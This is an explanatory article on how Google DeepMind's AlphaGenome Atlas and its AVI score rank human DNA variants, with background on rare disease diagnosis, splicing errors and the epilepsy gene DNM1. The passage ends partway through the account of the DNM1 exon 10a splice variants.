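# How AlphaGenome Atlas was used to find a disease variant in the gene DNM1

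## Why do rare disease cases stay unsolved after the whole genome has been read?

AlphaGenome Atlas is a database of computer predictions about human DNA. It estimates what each of the roughly 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome would do inside a cell. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, released it on 8 September 2026. The announcement, *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), included a case from rare disease research. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and colleagues at the Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, had re-examined unsolved cases using a score from the Atlas that ranks DNA changes by predicted impact. The score led them to a change that earlier research had overlooked in DNM1, a gene strongly linked to severe childhood epilepsy.

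*GREGOR* (Dawood, Heavner and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about one person in twenty has a rare disease, and that more than half of the people with a suspected rare disease lack a genetic diagnosis. Reading a patient's whole genome now takes two days and costs a few hundred dollars, according to *Whole genome sequencing in clinical practice* (Bagger, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2024). The hard part is working out which of the millions of differences in the patient's DNA is causing the illness.

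### Letters, genes and splicing

DNA is a long chain of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. The human genome is about 3.2 billion letters long. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference genome, the standard sequence that laboratories compare against. A single-nucleotide variant (SNV) changes one letter. Each letter could change to any of the three others, so there are about 9 billion possible SNVs.

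About 20,000 genes carry the instructions for proteins, but only 1.5% to 2% of the genome is coding DNA, the parts of those genes that directly encode proteins. The rest is non-coding DNA, much of which controls when genes switch on, in which tissues, and how strongly.

To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA. The copy contains exons, which the cell keeps, and introns between them, which it discards. In a step called splicing, the cell cuts out the introns and joins the exons into a finished message. It has to cut at exactly the right letters, and short sequences help mark where. For example, nearly every intron begins with GT and ends with AG.

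Here is a made-up gene, with exons in capitals, introns in small letters, and dots for a part left out. (Real RNA has a U wherever DNA has a T.)

```
usual gene       ATG CTG gtaagt....ttctttcttaacctcttctacag GAA GCT
usual message    ATG CTG GAA GCT

changed gene     ATG CTG gtaagt....ttctttcttagcctcttctacag GAA GCT
faulty message   ATG CTG CCT CTT CTA CAG GAA GCT
```

The two genes differ by one letter, which changes `taa` near the end of the intron to `tag`. If the cell treats this new AG as the end of the intron, the cut ends twelve letters too soon, and those letters stay in the message. Cells translate a message three letters at a time, adding one amino acid (a building block of protein) for each triplet, so the protein ends up with four extra amino acids. Eleven leftover letters would have done more damage, because every later triplet would start in the wrong place.

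A cryptic splice site is a sequence that the cell wrongly treats as an exon boundary. Most new AGs never become one. The pair appears about once every sixteen positions in random sequence, and the `gtaagt` at the start of the made-up intron already contains one that does no harm. Whether a cell cuts at a given AG depends on the letters around it, such as the run of Cs and Ts that usually comes just before a true intron end. A text search can find a new AG, but it takes a good predictive model or an experiment to tell whether the cell will use it.

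A deep intronic variant lies inside an intron, away from the normal exon boundary. When the variant is far from any exon, the damage often comes from a new boundary that pairs with a dormant one nearby. The cell then keeps the piece of intron between them as an extra exon, called a pseudoexon.

### One patient's genome, filter by filter

Suppose a child has severe epilepsy and two healthy parents. Sequencing the child's whole genome yields about 5 million variants, according to Bagger and colleagues. That is too many for anyone to read through, so software discards most of them. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules used by one automated pipeline, which Genomics England built for the 100,000 Genomes Project, a national sequencing programme in the UK.

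One rule keeps only rare variants, because a variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to explain a severe childhood disease. The pipeline keeps variants below 0.1% frequency in reference populations when one faulty copy of a gene is enough to cause illness (dominant inheritance), and allows up to 1% when both copies must be faulty (recessive inheritance). How well this filter works depends on the reference data. Tallman and colleagues found that patients of East African ancestry had nearly three times as many variants left for manual review as patients of European ancestry, partly because the databases represent them poorly. However, the share of patients who got a diagnosis was similar after adjustment.

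When the parents' DNA is available, inheritance can rule out many variants. If a dominant disorder appears in a child of healthy parents, the most likely cause is a new variant that neither parent has, and a person has only about 75 of those. The pipeline also checks which gene each variant is in. Experts maintain lists, or panels, of genes with known links to each group of diseases, and a variant outside the relevant panel is not normally reviewed. Finally, the software keeps a variant only if it predicts that the variant will alter a protein.

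A 2026 case report, *A novel hemizygous nonsense variant in PPP1R3F gene*, gives the number of variants left at each stage of the search for a boy with developmental delay and autism. Exome sequencing, a cheaper test that reads only the exons and a few letters on either side, found 25,556 variants. Of these, 731 were rare, and 531 of the rare ones were predicted to harm a protein. Four of the affected genes matched the boy's symptoms. Three of those cause disease only when both copies are faulty, and he had only one faulty copy of each, so one variant remained.

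Now suppose the child with epilepsy has a deep intronic variant that creates a false splice site. A genome test reads that stretch of DNA, which an exome test would skip. The variant meets most of the rules because it is rare, neither parent has it, and it is in a gene on the epilepsy panel. But it fails the rule on protein effect because the software labels it "intronic", which for a variant deep in an intron normally means no change to the protein. As a result, no one looks at the variant, even though it is in the patient's file.

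Laboratories know that disease variants can lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome, but they limit their search to those parts to keep the number of candidates manageable. A typical genome has roughly 3 million simple variants, of which about 45,000 lie in coding exons. Including the rest would give laboratories more than sixty times as many variants to consider, and almost all of the additions would be harmless.

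Some laboratories search only part of the introns. *The genomic medicine center Karolinska 10-year report on genome sequencing* (Lindstrand, Lagerstedt-Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm check introns up to 20 letters from an exon. Further in, they consider variants that already appear in ClinVar, a public archive of variants and their medical interpretation. They look at every rare intronic variant only when the symptoms point to one or two genes. Epilepsy seldom points to so few, and the hospital's epilepsy panel has 565 genes. In a test on 3,042 disease-causing variants that the hospital had already reported, its ranking software gave the correct variant a median rank of 2 and placed only 20 below fiftieth. That is impressive, but the test included only variants the laboratory had already found, so it doesn't show how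 many were missed.

Specialists then classify each remaining variant as benign, likely benign, of uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic, using criteria drawn up by two US professional bodies. Reports to patients mostly list variants classified as likely pathogenic or pathogenic.

### How many cases stay unsolved

Lindstrand and colleagues report a diagnosis for 22.6% of 15,644 people whose genomes the Stockholm hospital sequenced, and for 26% of those tested on the epilepsy panel. *PFMG2025* reports a diagnosis in 30.6% of 12,737 results for rare disease and inherited cancer risk from France's national programme. *Detecting pathogenic structural variation in families with undiagnosed rare disease*, a 2026 paper from a Scottish programme that had diagnosed 23% of its families, gives a typical range of 25% to 41% for such projects. So about six to eight in ten patients remain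 undiagnosed after genome sequencing. The rate depends largely on which patients each programme accepts and how many easy cases earlier tests have already solved.

Genome sequencing has so far not solved far more cases than exome sequencing, although exome sequencing reads only about 2% of the genome. CHEO Research Institute's *Genome sequencing shows similar success rates to exome sequencing* (2026) reports that the two tests performed similarly in 1,048 patients in Ontario. *Evaluating genome sequencing strategies* (2025) covered 335 children and adults who were sequenced together with both parents. Genome sequencing found a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 36.1% of cases, compared with 35.1% for standard testing.

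Dawood and colleagues describe a study of 822 families in which genome sequencing gave 218 patients a diagnosis. An exome test should have been able to detect 72% of the variants responsible. The other 28% were of kinds that exome tests detect poorly, including deep intronic variants. The 98% of the genome that exome tests leave out yields few diagnoses, partly because most of the disease-causing variants that geneticists can recognise are in coding DNA, and partly because the filters geneticists use favour coding DNA. Nobody knows how much each reason contributes.

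In *Genome sequencing reveals the impact of pseudoexons in rare genetic disease* (2025), Pitsava, Hawley and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 353 families, most of whom had already had inconclusive genetic testing. They found a diagnosis for 54 families (15.3%). In 14 of the 54, the earlier test had detected the variant, but the laboratory had not reported it because nobody then knew the gene's link to the disease or the variant's significance. In 30, the earlier test had not covered the right stretch of DNA. Five of the 54 diagnoses involved deep intronic variants, all of which produced pseudoexons.

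One of the five was a newborn girl with maple syrup urine disease, a disorder in which the body cannot break down certain amino acids. Doctors knew this from her blood chemistry and her sister's identical diagnosis, but a nine-gene panel, a single-gene test and an exome had all come back negative. Genome sequencing found a one-letter change in both copies of DBT, a gene known to cause the disease, 4,218 letters from the nearest exon. RNA sequencing, which reads the messages a cell has made, then revealed the pseudoexon.

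Existing software for predicting splicing errors did not settle any of these five cases. SpliceAI, a widely used program, gave all of them scores that geneticists treat as inconclusive. Many laboratories also rely on ready-made tables of SpliceAI scores, which include new boundaries only within 50 letters of the variant. Pitsava and colleagues had to rerun the program with a window of at least 500 letters before it detected the new intron ends.

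Five families out of 353 is 1.4%, so expectations of any tool for reading introns should be modest. The figure is probably an underestimate, since researchers can count only the deep intronic variants they recognise, but many unsolved cases have other causes. Dawood and colleagues list many of them. Geneticists have linked just over 5,000 protein-coding genes to disease, and by one estimate more than 10,000 links between genes and diseases remain undiscovered. Standard sequencing reads DNA in short fragments and can miss long repeats and large rearrangements. Some patients have variants in several genes. A candidate variant may also be found in only one patient worldwide, which leaves researchers no other case to compare it with.

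### The GREGoR Consortium

The Genomics Research to Elucidate the Genetics of Rare Diseases (GREGoR) Consortium works on such cases. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the National Institutes of Health, has funded it since 2021. NHGRI's *The GREGoR Consortium* lists five research centres, at Stanford University, the Broad Institute, Baylor College of Medicine, the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Washington. The University of Washington also hosts the consortium's data coordinating centre. O'Donnell-Luria leads the Broad centre. Most of Pitsava and colleagues' 353 families came through the Irvine centre.

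*Building an Interoperable Rare Disease Multi-omic Resource* (Heavner, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GREGoR consortium had released data on 12,292 people from 5,029 families by May 2026. Of the patients at the centre of each family, 84.1% still have no diagnosis, mainly because most families joined after earlier testing, usually an exome, had failed to explain the illness.

The consortium's researchers first reanalyze the data that families already have, because a gene with no known link to disease at the first analysis may have been linked to one a few years later. They then sequence whole genomes, and for some families add RNA sequencing or long-read sequencing, which reads unbroken stretches of 10,000 letters or more. RNA can show a splicing error directly, but only if the sample comes from a tissue where the gene is active. Blood is easy to collect, but it may contain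 too little RNA from a gene that is active mainly in the brain. Short-read RNA data exist for only 1,303 participants. The consortium also commissions laboratory experiments on candidate variants and shares its data with outside researchers through a government-run cloud platform.

Many cases stay unsolved even after researchers find candidates. Heavner and colleagues count 2,252 candidate findings in 1,606 people, 844 of whose cases remain unsolved. Moez Dawood, the lead author of GREGoR's overview paper, told Fred Hutch's *From Data to Diagnosis* (2026) that the central difficulty ahead was non-coding DNA: "How do we interpret noncoding or regulatory variants at scale and with confidence?" The Atlas ranks variants by the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score, which rates coding and non-coding variants on a single scale, so a deep intronic variant is not excluded merely because it is intronic.

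## What does AlphaGenome Atlas predict, and how does its score rank a variant?

AlphaGenome is a model that takes a stretch of DNA and predicts the results of laboratory measurements on it. AlphaGenome Atlas stores those predictions for every possible single-nucleotide variant (SNV). A separate, much smaller model produces the AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score by combining a variant's AlphaGenome predictions with other evidence. The result is then ranked against all other SNVs.

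### The AlphaGenome model

Google DeepMind (2025) opened AlphaGenome to non-commercial researchers in June 2025. The model takes up to a million letters of DNA at a time and predicts 5,930 tracks for human cells and 1,128 for mouse cells (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*). Each track is a row of values along the DNA that predicts the result of one kind of experiment in one tissue or cell type. One track might give the amount of RNA that liver cells make from each letter of a gene. The tracks cover gene activity, splicing, the proteins attached to the DNA, how open the DNA is to proteins, and how it folds.

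The long input matters because the sequences that control a gene can lie far from it. Of 471 experimentally confirmed pairs of a gene and a distant control sequence, 465 fit within a million letters. SpliceAI, the splicing program from the previous section, works from about 10,000 letters. AlphaGenome predicts splicing letter by letter. Some older models accepted several hundred thousand letters, but they predicted in blocks of 32 or 128, which is too coarse to show where a cell cuts its RNA.

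Google DeepMind trained AlphaGenome on the human and mouse reference genomes, paired with measurements from cells. The developers first trained a group of "teacher" models on the measurements. They then trained a single "student" model to reproduce the teachers' combined predictions, including those for randomly altered sequences. AlphaGenome therefore predicts a variant's effects indirectly, by applying patterns it learned from comparing sequences and measurements at different places in the reference genome. To check that the patterns hold for DNA outside the training data, Avsec and colleagues trained separate versions on three quarters of the genome and tested them on the rest.

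The model has trouble with control sequences more than 100,000 DNA letters from the gene they control, and with differences between tissues. It doesn't estimate how certain its predictions are. It also predicts only molecular effects, so it can't determine whether a change in splicing will make anyone ill.

### From a changed letter to a splicing score

To score a variant, a researcher runs AlphaGenome on the reference sequence, runs it again with the one letter changed, and compares the predictions. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives a rule for each type of output. For openness of the DNA, the software adds up the predicted signal for each sequence across 501 letters centred on the variant, then takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two sums, so a doubling of the signal scores about +1 and a halving about −1. For gene expression, it compares the average predicted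 RNA signal over the gene's exons.

Splicing takes more work, because a cell has to recognise a boundary, choose it over its competitors, and join it to a partner. AlphaGenome has a separate output for each of these:

- **Splice sites:** the probability that a given letter marks the start or end of an intron.
- **Splice site usage:** how often the cell uses that site when others are available.
- **Splice junctions:** how many RNA fragments would show a particular start joined to a particular end, which indicates how often the cell cuts out that exact intron.

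A false site can resemble a real one and still do little harm if the cell nearly always uses the real site next to it. The usage prediction helps separate such cases from damaging ones.

This example uses the made-up gene from the previous section, in which one changed letter created a new AG twelve letters before the true end of the intron. The figures below are also invented.

| Prediction | Usual gene | Changed gene | Size of change |
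|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability that the new AG is an intron end | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Probability that the true end is an intron end | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Usage of the new AG | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Usage of the true end | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| RNA fragments joined at the new AG | 0.5 | 30 | 4.09 |
| RNA fragments joined at the true end | 50 | 20 | 0.92 |

The last two changes are differences between natural logarithms, so they reflect the ratio between the counts. Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* combines the largest change of each type into a merged splicing score:

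```
merged score = site change + usage change + (junction change / 5)
             = 0.78 + 0.69 + (4.09 / 5)
             = 2.29
```

Dividing the junction term by five keeps its larger values from outweighing the other terms. Most variants score between 0 and 6, and those above 1 generally have a large effect. The documentation doesn't yet include a recommended cut-off.

The merged score doesn't distinguish the direction of a change. It rises whether a variant removes a true splice site or creates a false one, so a researcher who finds a high score still has to check the underlying tracks to see the predicted effect. Avsec and colleagues illustrate this with a one-letter change in the gene COL6A2. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant would disrupt one intron start, create another and lengthen the exon. RNA from the aorta of a person with one copy of the variant had the same error.

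### What the Atlas stores

AlphaGenome takes just under a second per variant on one high-end chip. At one second each, 9 billion variants would take that chip about 285 years. Google DeepMind ran the calculation once, on its own computers, and stored the results.

Jun Cheng, Kyle Taylor and colleagues describe the Atlas in a September 2026 preprint, *AlphaGenome Atlas: in silico mutagenesis of the entire human genome*. According to Switzerland Omics (2026), a genomics blog that explains the preprint, the database holds about 27,000 numbers per variant on average. Roughly 15,000 of them describe the predicted change. The rest give the strength of the signal at that location without the variant, which helps because a doubling may mean little where a gene is barely active.

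Across 9 billion variants, that comes to about 240 trillion numbers. The full dataset takes up a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, but few users need all of it. The file of AVI scores is 88.5 gigabytes and the file of merged splicing scores is 20.6 gigabytes, so a laboratory can download them and match them against a patient's list of variants. Researchers can also search the Atlas through a website. Zitnik Lab's *Alphagenome Tools*, the documentation for a Harvard group's software, describes an Atlas query as a database lookup that doesn't run the model. One query can return the scores for every possible SNV in a stretch of up to 10,000 letters.

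The Atlas also covers more than 100 million insertions and deletions, in which a person has gained or lost DNA letters. It includes only those already observed in people, because the number of possible ones is practically unlimited. A patient's new deletion may therefore have no entry, and a researcher would have to run AlphaGenome itself. They would also have to run it for combinations of variants, because each entry describes one change to an otherwise standard genome. If two neighbouring variants create a splice site only when they occur together, neither entry will show it.

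Genetics laboratories have long looked up ready-made scores for variants, including those from SpliceAI and CADD. Switzerland Omics argues that the Atlas's advance is the information behind its scores. CADD ranks variants by how harmful they are likely to be, while the Atlas can also predict a specific effect, such as the loss of a splice site in nerve cells.

### Eighteen inputs and one number

Each variant has 15,000 predictions, too many for a person to read when comparing millions of variants. The raw AlphaGenome scores are also hard to compare with one another because a splicing score of 1 and an expression score of 1 measure different things. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the developers give no calibrated threshold for either. AVI addresses these problems by reducing the evidence to 18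 inputs and learning how much weight to give each.

| Source | Input | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---:|---|
| AlphaGenome | DNase-seq and ATAC-seq | 2 | How open the DNA is to other proteins |
| AlphaGenome | Transcription-factor ChIP-seq | 1 | Binding by proteins that control genes |
| AlphaGenome | Histone ChIP-seq | 1 | Chemical marks on the proteins that DNA wraps around |
| AlphaGenome | CAGE and PRO-cap | 2 | Where and how often cells start copying a gene |
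| AlphaGenome | RNA-seq | 1 | Amount of RNA from a gene |
| AlphaGenome | Splicing | 1 | Changes to intron boundaries |
| AlphaGenome | Polyadenylation | 1 | Where the RNA message ends |
| AlphaGenome | Contact maps | 1 | How the DNA folds |
| AlphaMissense | Protein score | 1 | Likely harm from swapping one amino acid for another |
| Gene annotation | Protein-disruption flags | 3 | A new stop signal or shifted reading frame, a lost start, or a lost stop |
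| Comparison of species | Conservation | 2 | How little the position has changed during evolution |
| Variant type | Insertion and deletion flags | 2 | Whether letters were added or removed |

AlphaMissense is a model Google DeepMind released in 2023. It scores missense variants, the changes in coding DNA that replace one amino acid with another, from 0 (probably harmless) to 1 (probably harmful). AVI uses AlphaMissense because AlphaGenome doesn't predict how well a protein works, and a missense variant can stop a protein from working without changing the amount of RNA or its splicing.

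Conservation can suggest that a DNA letter matters, but not what it does. If a letter has stayed the same in hundreds of mammal species, changes to it were probably harmful and died out.

AlphaMissense and the protein-disruption flags normally contribute nothing to the score of a deep intronic variant, so a high AVI score has to come from AlphaGenome's predictions, conservation, or both. Because none of the 18 inputs specifies a tissue, a researcher has to check the detailed predictions to find out whether a predicted splicing error would occur in the brain.

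AVI combines the inputs with a formula that has three parts:

```
raw score =  (w1 × x1) + ... + (w16 × x16) + b     weights made for this variant
           + (u1 × x1) + ... + (u16 × x16) + c     weights shared by all variants
           + d                                     insertion or deletion adjustment
```

Here x1 to x16 are the inputs other than the insertion and deletion flags. The weights u1 to u16 are shared by all variants. A small neural network takes all 18 inputs for a variant and produces the weights w1 to w16 for that combination. b, c and d are constants, and b is also set separately for each variant. For an SNV, both flags are zero.

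As a simplified example with three inputs, suppose a variant has values of 2.3 for splicing, 0.5 for conservation and 0.2 for expression, and the shared weights are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. Leaving out the constants, the shared part is 0.92 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 1.32. Because the splicing value is high, the network might produce weights of 1.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for this variant, which add 2.53 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 2.65. The raw score is then 1.32 + 2.65 = 3.97, mostly from splicing. For a missense variant, the network could instead put most of the weight on AlphaMissense.

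The extra weights let the importance of a splicing prediction depend on the other evidence. With only the shared weights, it would count equally in every situation. The network can't make the extra weights negative, so it can change how much an input counts but not reverse its effect on the score.

The released score is the average of raw scores from six such models, which differ slightly in size and design. All six are tiny, with two layers of 16 or 32 units as Switzerland Omics describes them, which gives the larger version roughly 2,000 adjustable numbers. Nearly all the biological detail comes from AlphaGenome and the other inputs, and AVI only learns how to weigh them.

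### Rarity as a stand-in for harm

To learn those weights, AVI needed examples of damaging and harmless variants. A model trained on the classified variants in ClinVar, the obvious source, could reproduce the bias toward coding DNA that leaves deep intronic variants unexamined. ClinVar contains mostly the kinds of variants that laboratories already know how to recognise, and specialists often use existing prediction scores when they classify them.

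Cheng and colleagues instead used rarity to label their training variants, which came from gnomAD, a public catalogue of variants from hundreds of thousands of people. A variant that seriously harms survival or reproduction tends to stay rare, because the people who carry it have fewer children on average. They labelled variants with a frequency below 0.1% as "proxy impactful" and more common ones as "proxy neutral". For each variant, they used a cautious estimate of its frequency in the ancestry group where it was most common, so a variant that is common in one group counts as neutral even if it is rare everywhere else.

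Some changes also happen more often than others for chemical reasons, which affects how common they become. To stop AVI from learning mutation rates instead of harm, the researchers sorted one-letter changes into 96 groups and balanced the rare and common variants within each group. The groups combine the six basic kinds of one-letter change, treating the two strands of DNA as equivalent, with the sixteen possible pairs of neighbouring letters. The researchers balanced insertions and deletions by length.

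The labels are still very noisy. Most rare variants are harmless and are rare only because they arose recently. Suppose that 5 in every 100 rare variants are harmful and that no common ones are. Even a perfect model couldn't tell the other 95 from common variants. AVI can still learn from such data, because features like a broken splice site will turn up more often among the rare variants. But its raw output reflects, at best, how much a variant resembles the rare ones, so it can't be used as a probability of harm.

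Rarity is also more useful for identifying disease variants in some diseases than in others. A variant that causes severe childhood epilepsy with a single copy is unlikely to reach a frequency of 0.1%, because few people who have it will have children. In recessive disease, people with one faulty copy are usually healthy and can pass it on for many generations, so the Genomics England pipeline in the previous section accepts recessive candidates up to 1%. A recessive disease variant with a frequency of 0.5% would count as neutral in AVI's training, which uses the 0.1% threshold that Switzerland Omics calls "pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary".

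Frequency is used only to label the training data and is not one of the 18 inputs, so AVI can still rank the rare variants left after a laboratory filters out the common ones. It can also score a variant that has never been found in anyone.

### Reading the scale

The last step turns the raw score into a rank among all scored SNVs:

```
AVI score = -10 × log10(fraction of SNVs that rank as high or higher)
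```

If 1% of SNVs rank as high as a variant or higher, the fraction is 0.01. Its base-10 logarithm is −2, and multiplying that by −10 gives an AVI score of 20. With each additional ten points, a tenth as many SNVs rank as high or higher.

| AVI score | Position among all SNVs | SNVs at or above this score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | Top 10% | About 900 million |
| 20 | Top 1% | About 90 million |
| 30 | Top 0.1% | About 9 million |
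| 40 | Top 0.01% | About 900,000 |

Each three-point increase in the score roughly halves the share of variants that score at least that high. A variant with a score of 33 is in about the top 0.05%.

The score only compares a variant with other SNVs, so a score of 20 does not mean a 99% chance that the variant causes disease. One percent of SNVs would score 20 or more even if all of them were harmless.

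A child has roughly 75 new variants that neither parent has. If these fell evenly across all possible SNVs, each would have a 1% chance of scoring at least 20. The chance that all 75 score lower would be 0.99^75, or about 47%, so around half of all healthy children would have at least one new variant with a score of 20 or more. About 7% would have one with a score of 30 or more. These are rough estimates because new mutations don't fall quite evenly, but they show why a high score in a patient is weak evidence by itself.

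The AVI score also doesn't account for the patient's symptoms, how the disease runs in the family, how many faulty copies of the gene the patient has, or whether anyone has linked the gene to a disease. Laboratories have to consider that evidence separately, because a variant that scores 35 is still a poor candidate for explaining epilepsy if its gene has nothing to do with epilepsy. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for clinical use.

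The AVI score ranks variants. A laboratory might have several hundred rare variants in genes that fit a patient's symptoms, most of them in introns, and can use the score to examine the most likely causes first. Benchmarks can measure how often the true cause ranks near the top.

### Where a score comes from

Two variants can score 30 for unrelated reasons. One might destroy a splice site, while the other replaces an important amino acid. The Atlas therefore includes feature attributions, which split each AVI prediction into the contributions of its inputs.

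It calculates them with SHAP, a method based on an idea from game theory for sharing a reward fairly among the members of a team. Inputs can affect each other, which makes their contributions hard to separate. For example, a model might have only two inputs, splicing and conservation, and a raw score of 0 when it has neither. Splicing alone raises the score to 2.0, conservation alone raises it to 0.5, and both together raise it to 3.5. That is 1.0 more than their separate effects added together, and it isn't obvious how to divide the extra 1.0 between them.

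SHAP adds the inputs in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Credit to splicing | Credit to conservation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Splicing, then conservation | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Conservation, then splicing | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The two averages add up to 3.5, the full score. In practice, the starting point is a typical prediction rather than zero, and an attribution can be negative if the input lowers the score.

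When a variant has a large splicing attribution, a researcher can use AlphaGenome's splicing tracks to see where the predicted new boundary is, then check the RNA of real cells. A score that comes mostly from conservation is less helpful because it suggests that the position matters without giving a reason.

Attributions explain the model's calculation but can't confirm that it is right. If AlphaGenome wrongly predicts a splicing error, the attribution will still point to splicing. Attributions can also split credit among inputs that measure nearly the same thing. For example, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq both measure how open the DNA is, so each may receive only part of the credit for a single effect.

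### AlphaGenome 2

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a successor model, which Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues describe in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. The user now specifies a tissue, cell type or cell state along with the DNA sequence. The original model learned mainly from measurements of tissue samples and cell lines, which blend many cells together. AlphaGenome 2 also learned from experiments on individual cells, which makes it better at distinguishing closely related cell types. The researchers compared it with specialised models and a fine-tuned version of AlphaGenome 1. At 90% precision, it found twice as many of the variants known to alter gene expression in particular cell types as those models did.

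The AVI scores in the Atlas come from the original model, AlphaGenome 1. Cheng and colleagues described the scores two months before AlphaGenome 2 appeared, and only AlphaGenome 1 can predict PRO-cap, one of the 18 inputs, according to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*. Gayoso and colleagues produced their own atlas, but it covers about 7 million variants, most of them too common to be candidates in a rare disease case. The main improvements they report are in predicting gene expression and the openness of DNA, rather than splicing, which the DNM1 variant disrupts.

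## What was already known about DNM1 and splicing errors?

Geneticists linked DNM1 to severe childhood epilepsy in 2014. By 2023 they had described two variants that create false splice sites just before one of the gene's exons. The variant that the Broad Institute researchers later found with the Atlas is in the same short stretch of intron.

### How dynamin-1 frees a vesicle

Nerve cells signal to each other with chemicals they store in vesicles, tiny sacs of membrane. A vesicle releases its contents by merging with the cell's outer membrane. To make new vesicles, the cell pulls small patches of that membrane back inside. Each patch bulges inward until only a narrow neck joins it to the surface.

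DNM1 encodes dynamin-1, the protein that cuts this neck. *A deep intronic variant in DNM1* (Harms, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) summarises how it works. Dynamin-1 molecules join in pairs, and the pairs link up into a spiral around the neck. The dynamin-1 then splits GTP, a small molecule that supplies energy. The spiral tightens, the neck breaks, and the vesicle comes free.

Most known disease variants in DNM1 affect either the protein's GTPase domain, which binds and splits GTP, or its middle domain, which holds molecules of the protein together.

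Because dynamin-1 works in groups, one faulty copy of the gene can do more harm than a missing copy. If one copy produced no protein, the cell would have half as much dynamin-1, but all of it would work. If instead half of the molecules were faulty and mixed at random with the normal ones, only one pair in four would have two normal molecules, and the chance that a group of ten was all normal would be 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Real spirals may tolerate a few faulty molecules, so the damage could be less severe than these numbers suggest. Geneticists call it a dominant-negative effect when a faulty protein stops the normal one from working.

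Evidence from patients who lack the protein supports this explanation. *Loss-of-function variants in DNM1* (Yigit, Sheffer and colleagues, 2021) found that variants that destroy the protein's function cause disease only when they affect both copies of the gene.

*Epileptic encephalopathy-causing mutations in DNM1 impair synaptic vesicle endocytosis* (2015) describes experiments in which researchers put normal and mutant versions of DNM1 into laboratory cell lines and measured how well the cells took in material from outside. Every mutant protein they tested reduced uptake in a dominant-negative manner. One, with a change in the middle domain, also disrupted the assembly of dynamin-1 into larger groups. The cell lines were not nerve cells, but the researchers also saw vesicle defects in the brains of mice with a middle-domain mutation.

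### DNM1 encephalopathy

These variants cause a developmental and epileptic encephalopathy (DEE), which combines hard-to-treat seizures with impaired development. von Spiczak, Helbig and colleagues (2017), in *DNM1 encephalopathy*, reviewed 21 patients. All had severe to profound intellectual disability, none could speak, and 17 could not walk. Nineteen had seizures, which began at a median age of 7.6 months, usually as infantile spasms (brief, sudden contractions of the body). Drugs failed to control the seizures in 15 of the 18 patients with treatment data.

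Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) later reviewed 33 cases, many of them the same patients, in *Clinical Assessments and EEG Analyses of Encephalopathies Associated With Dynamin-1 Mutation*. The median age at onset was 5 months, with a range from one day to four and a half years. According to Harms and colleagues, the medical literature described at least 60 people with the disorder by early 2023. It is rare even among severe epilepsies. DNM1 variants account for up to 2% of patients with infantile spasms or Lennox-Gastaut syndrome, a severe epilepsy that often follows infantile spasms.

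Nineteen of von Spiczak and colleagues' 21 patients had a *de novo* variant, meaning that neither parent had it. The other two were siblings who inherited theirs from a father with the variant in only some of his cells. All the variants were in the GTPase or middle domain. The researchers also plotted variants from the general population on the protein's structure and found none in the pocket that holds GTP or on the surfaces where middle domains touch.

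Patients with GTPase or middle-domain variants have similar symptoms, although the protein probably fails in different ways. Von Spiczak and colleagues predicted that most GTPase variants let the spiral form but stop it from cutting, while middle-domain variants prevent the spiral from assembling properly. Both splicing errors described below add amino acids to the middle domain.

### Exon 10a and exon 10b

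DNM1 has two alternative versions of its tenth exon, and each finished message contains only one of them.

```
DNA            exon 9 ---- exon 10b ---- exon 10a ---- exon 11

10a message    exon 9 | exon 10a | exon 11
10b message    exon 9 | exon 10b | exon 11
```

Exons 10a and 10b each encode 46 amino acids of the middle domain, and 11 of these differ between them. DNM1 has six known mRNA forms, three with exon 10a and three with exon 10b. Most disease variants are in exons that all six forms share.

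Researchers had studied DNM1 variants using a reference RNA message that contains exon 10b. In *A recurrent de novo splice site variant involving DNM1 exon 10a*, Parthasarathy, Ruggiero and colleagues (2022) checked whether this is the main form in the brain. They sequenced RNA from 39 brain samples from children without the disorder and found that the main form contains exon 10a instead. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, messages with exon 10a were 5.7 times as abundant as those with exon 10b.

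Mice provide further evidence that the 10b form can't make up for a faulty 10a form. A strain called *fitful* has a mutation in exon 10a that leaves the 10b protein intact, yet the mice develop seizures at two to three months of age. According to Harms and colleagues, normal 10a protein can prevent the seizures, but normal 10b protein can't.

### How to read the variant names

A variant's name depends on which message the laboratory counts along. The variant that Parthasarathy and colleagues studied is c.1197-8G>A in the 10a message:

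```
c.      positions are counted along the coding part of the message
1197    the first letter of exon 10a
-8      eight letters before it, inside the intron
G>A     a G has become an A
```

A plus sign means that the position is counted forward from the end of an exon. In the 10b message, exon 10b ends at letter 1335, and exon 10a is part of the long intron that follows. The same variant is therefore written as c.1335+1638G>A, because it lies 1,638 letters into that intron. The variant that Harms and colleagues found also has two names.

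| | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the 10a message | c.1197-8G>A | c.1197-46C>G |
| Name in the 10b message | c.1335+1638G>A | c.1335+1600C>G |
| Letters added to the 10a message | 6 | 45 |
| Amino acids added | 2 | 15 |
| Name of the protein change | p.(Arg399_Thr400insCysArg) | p.(Ile398_Arg399ins15) |

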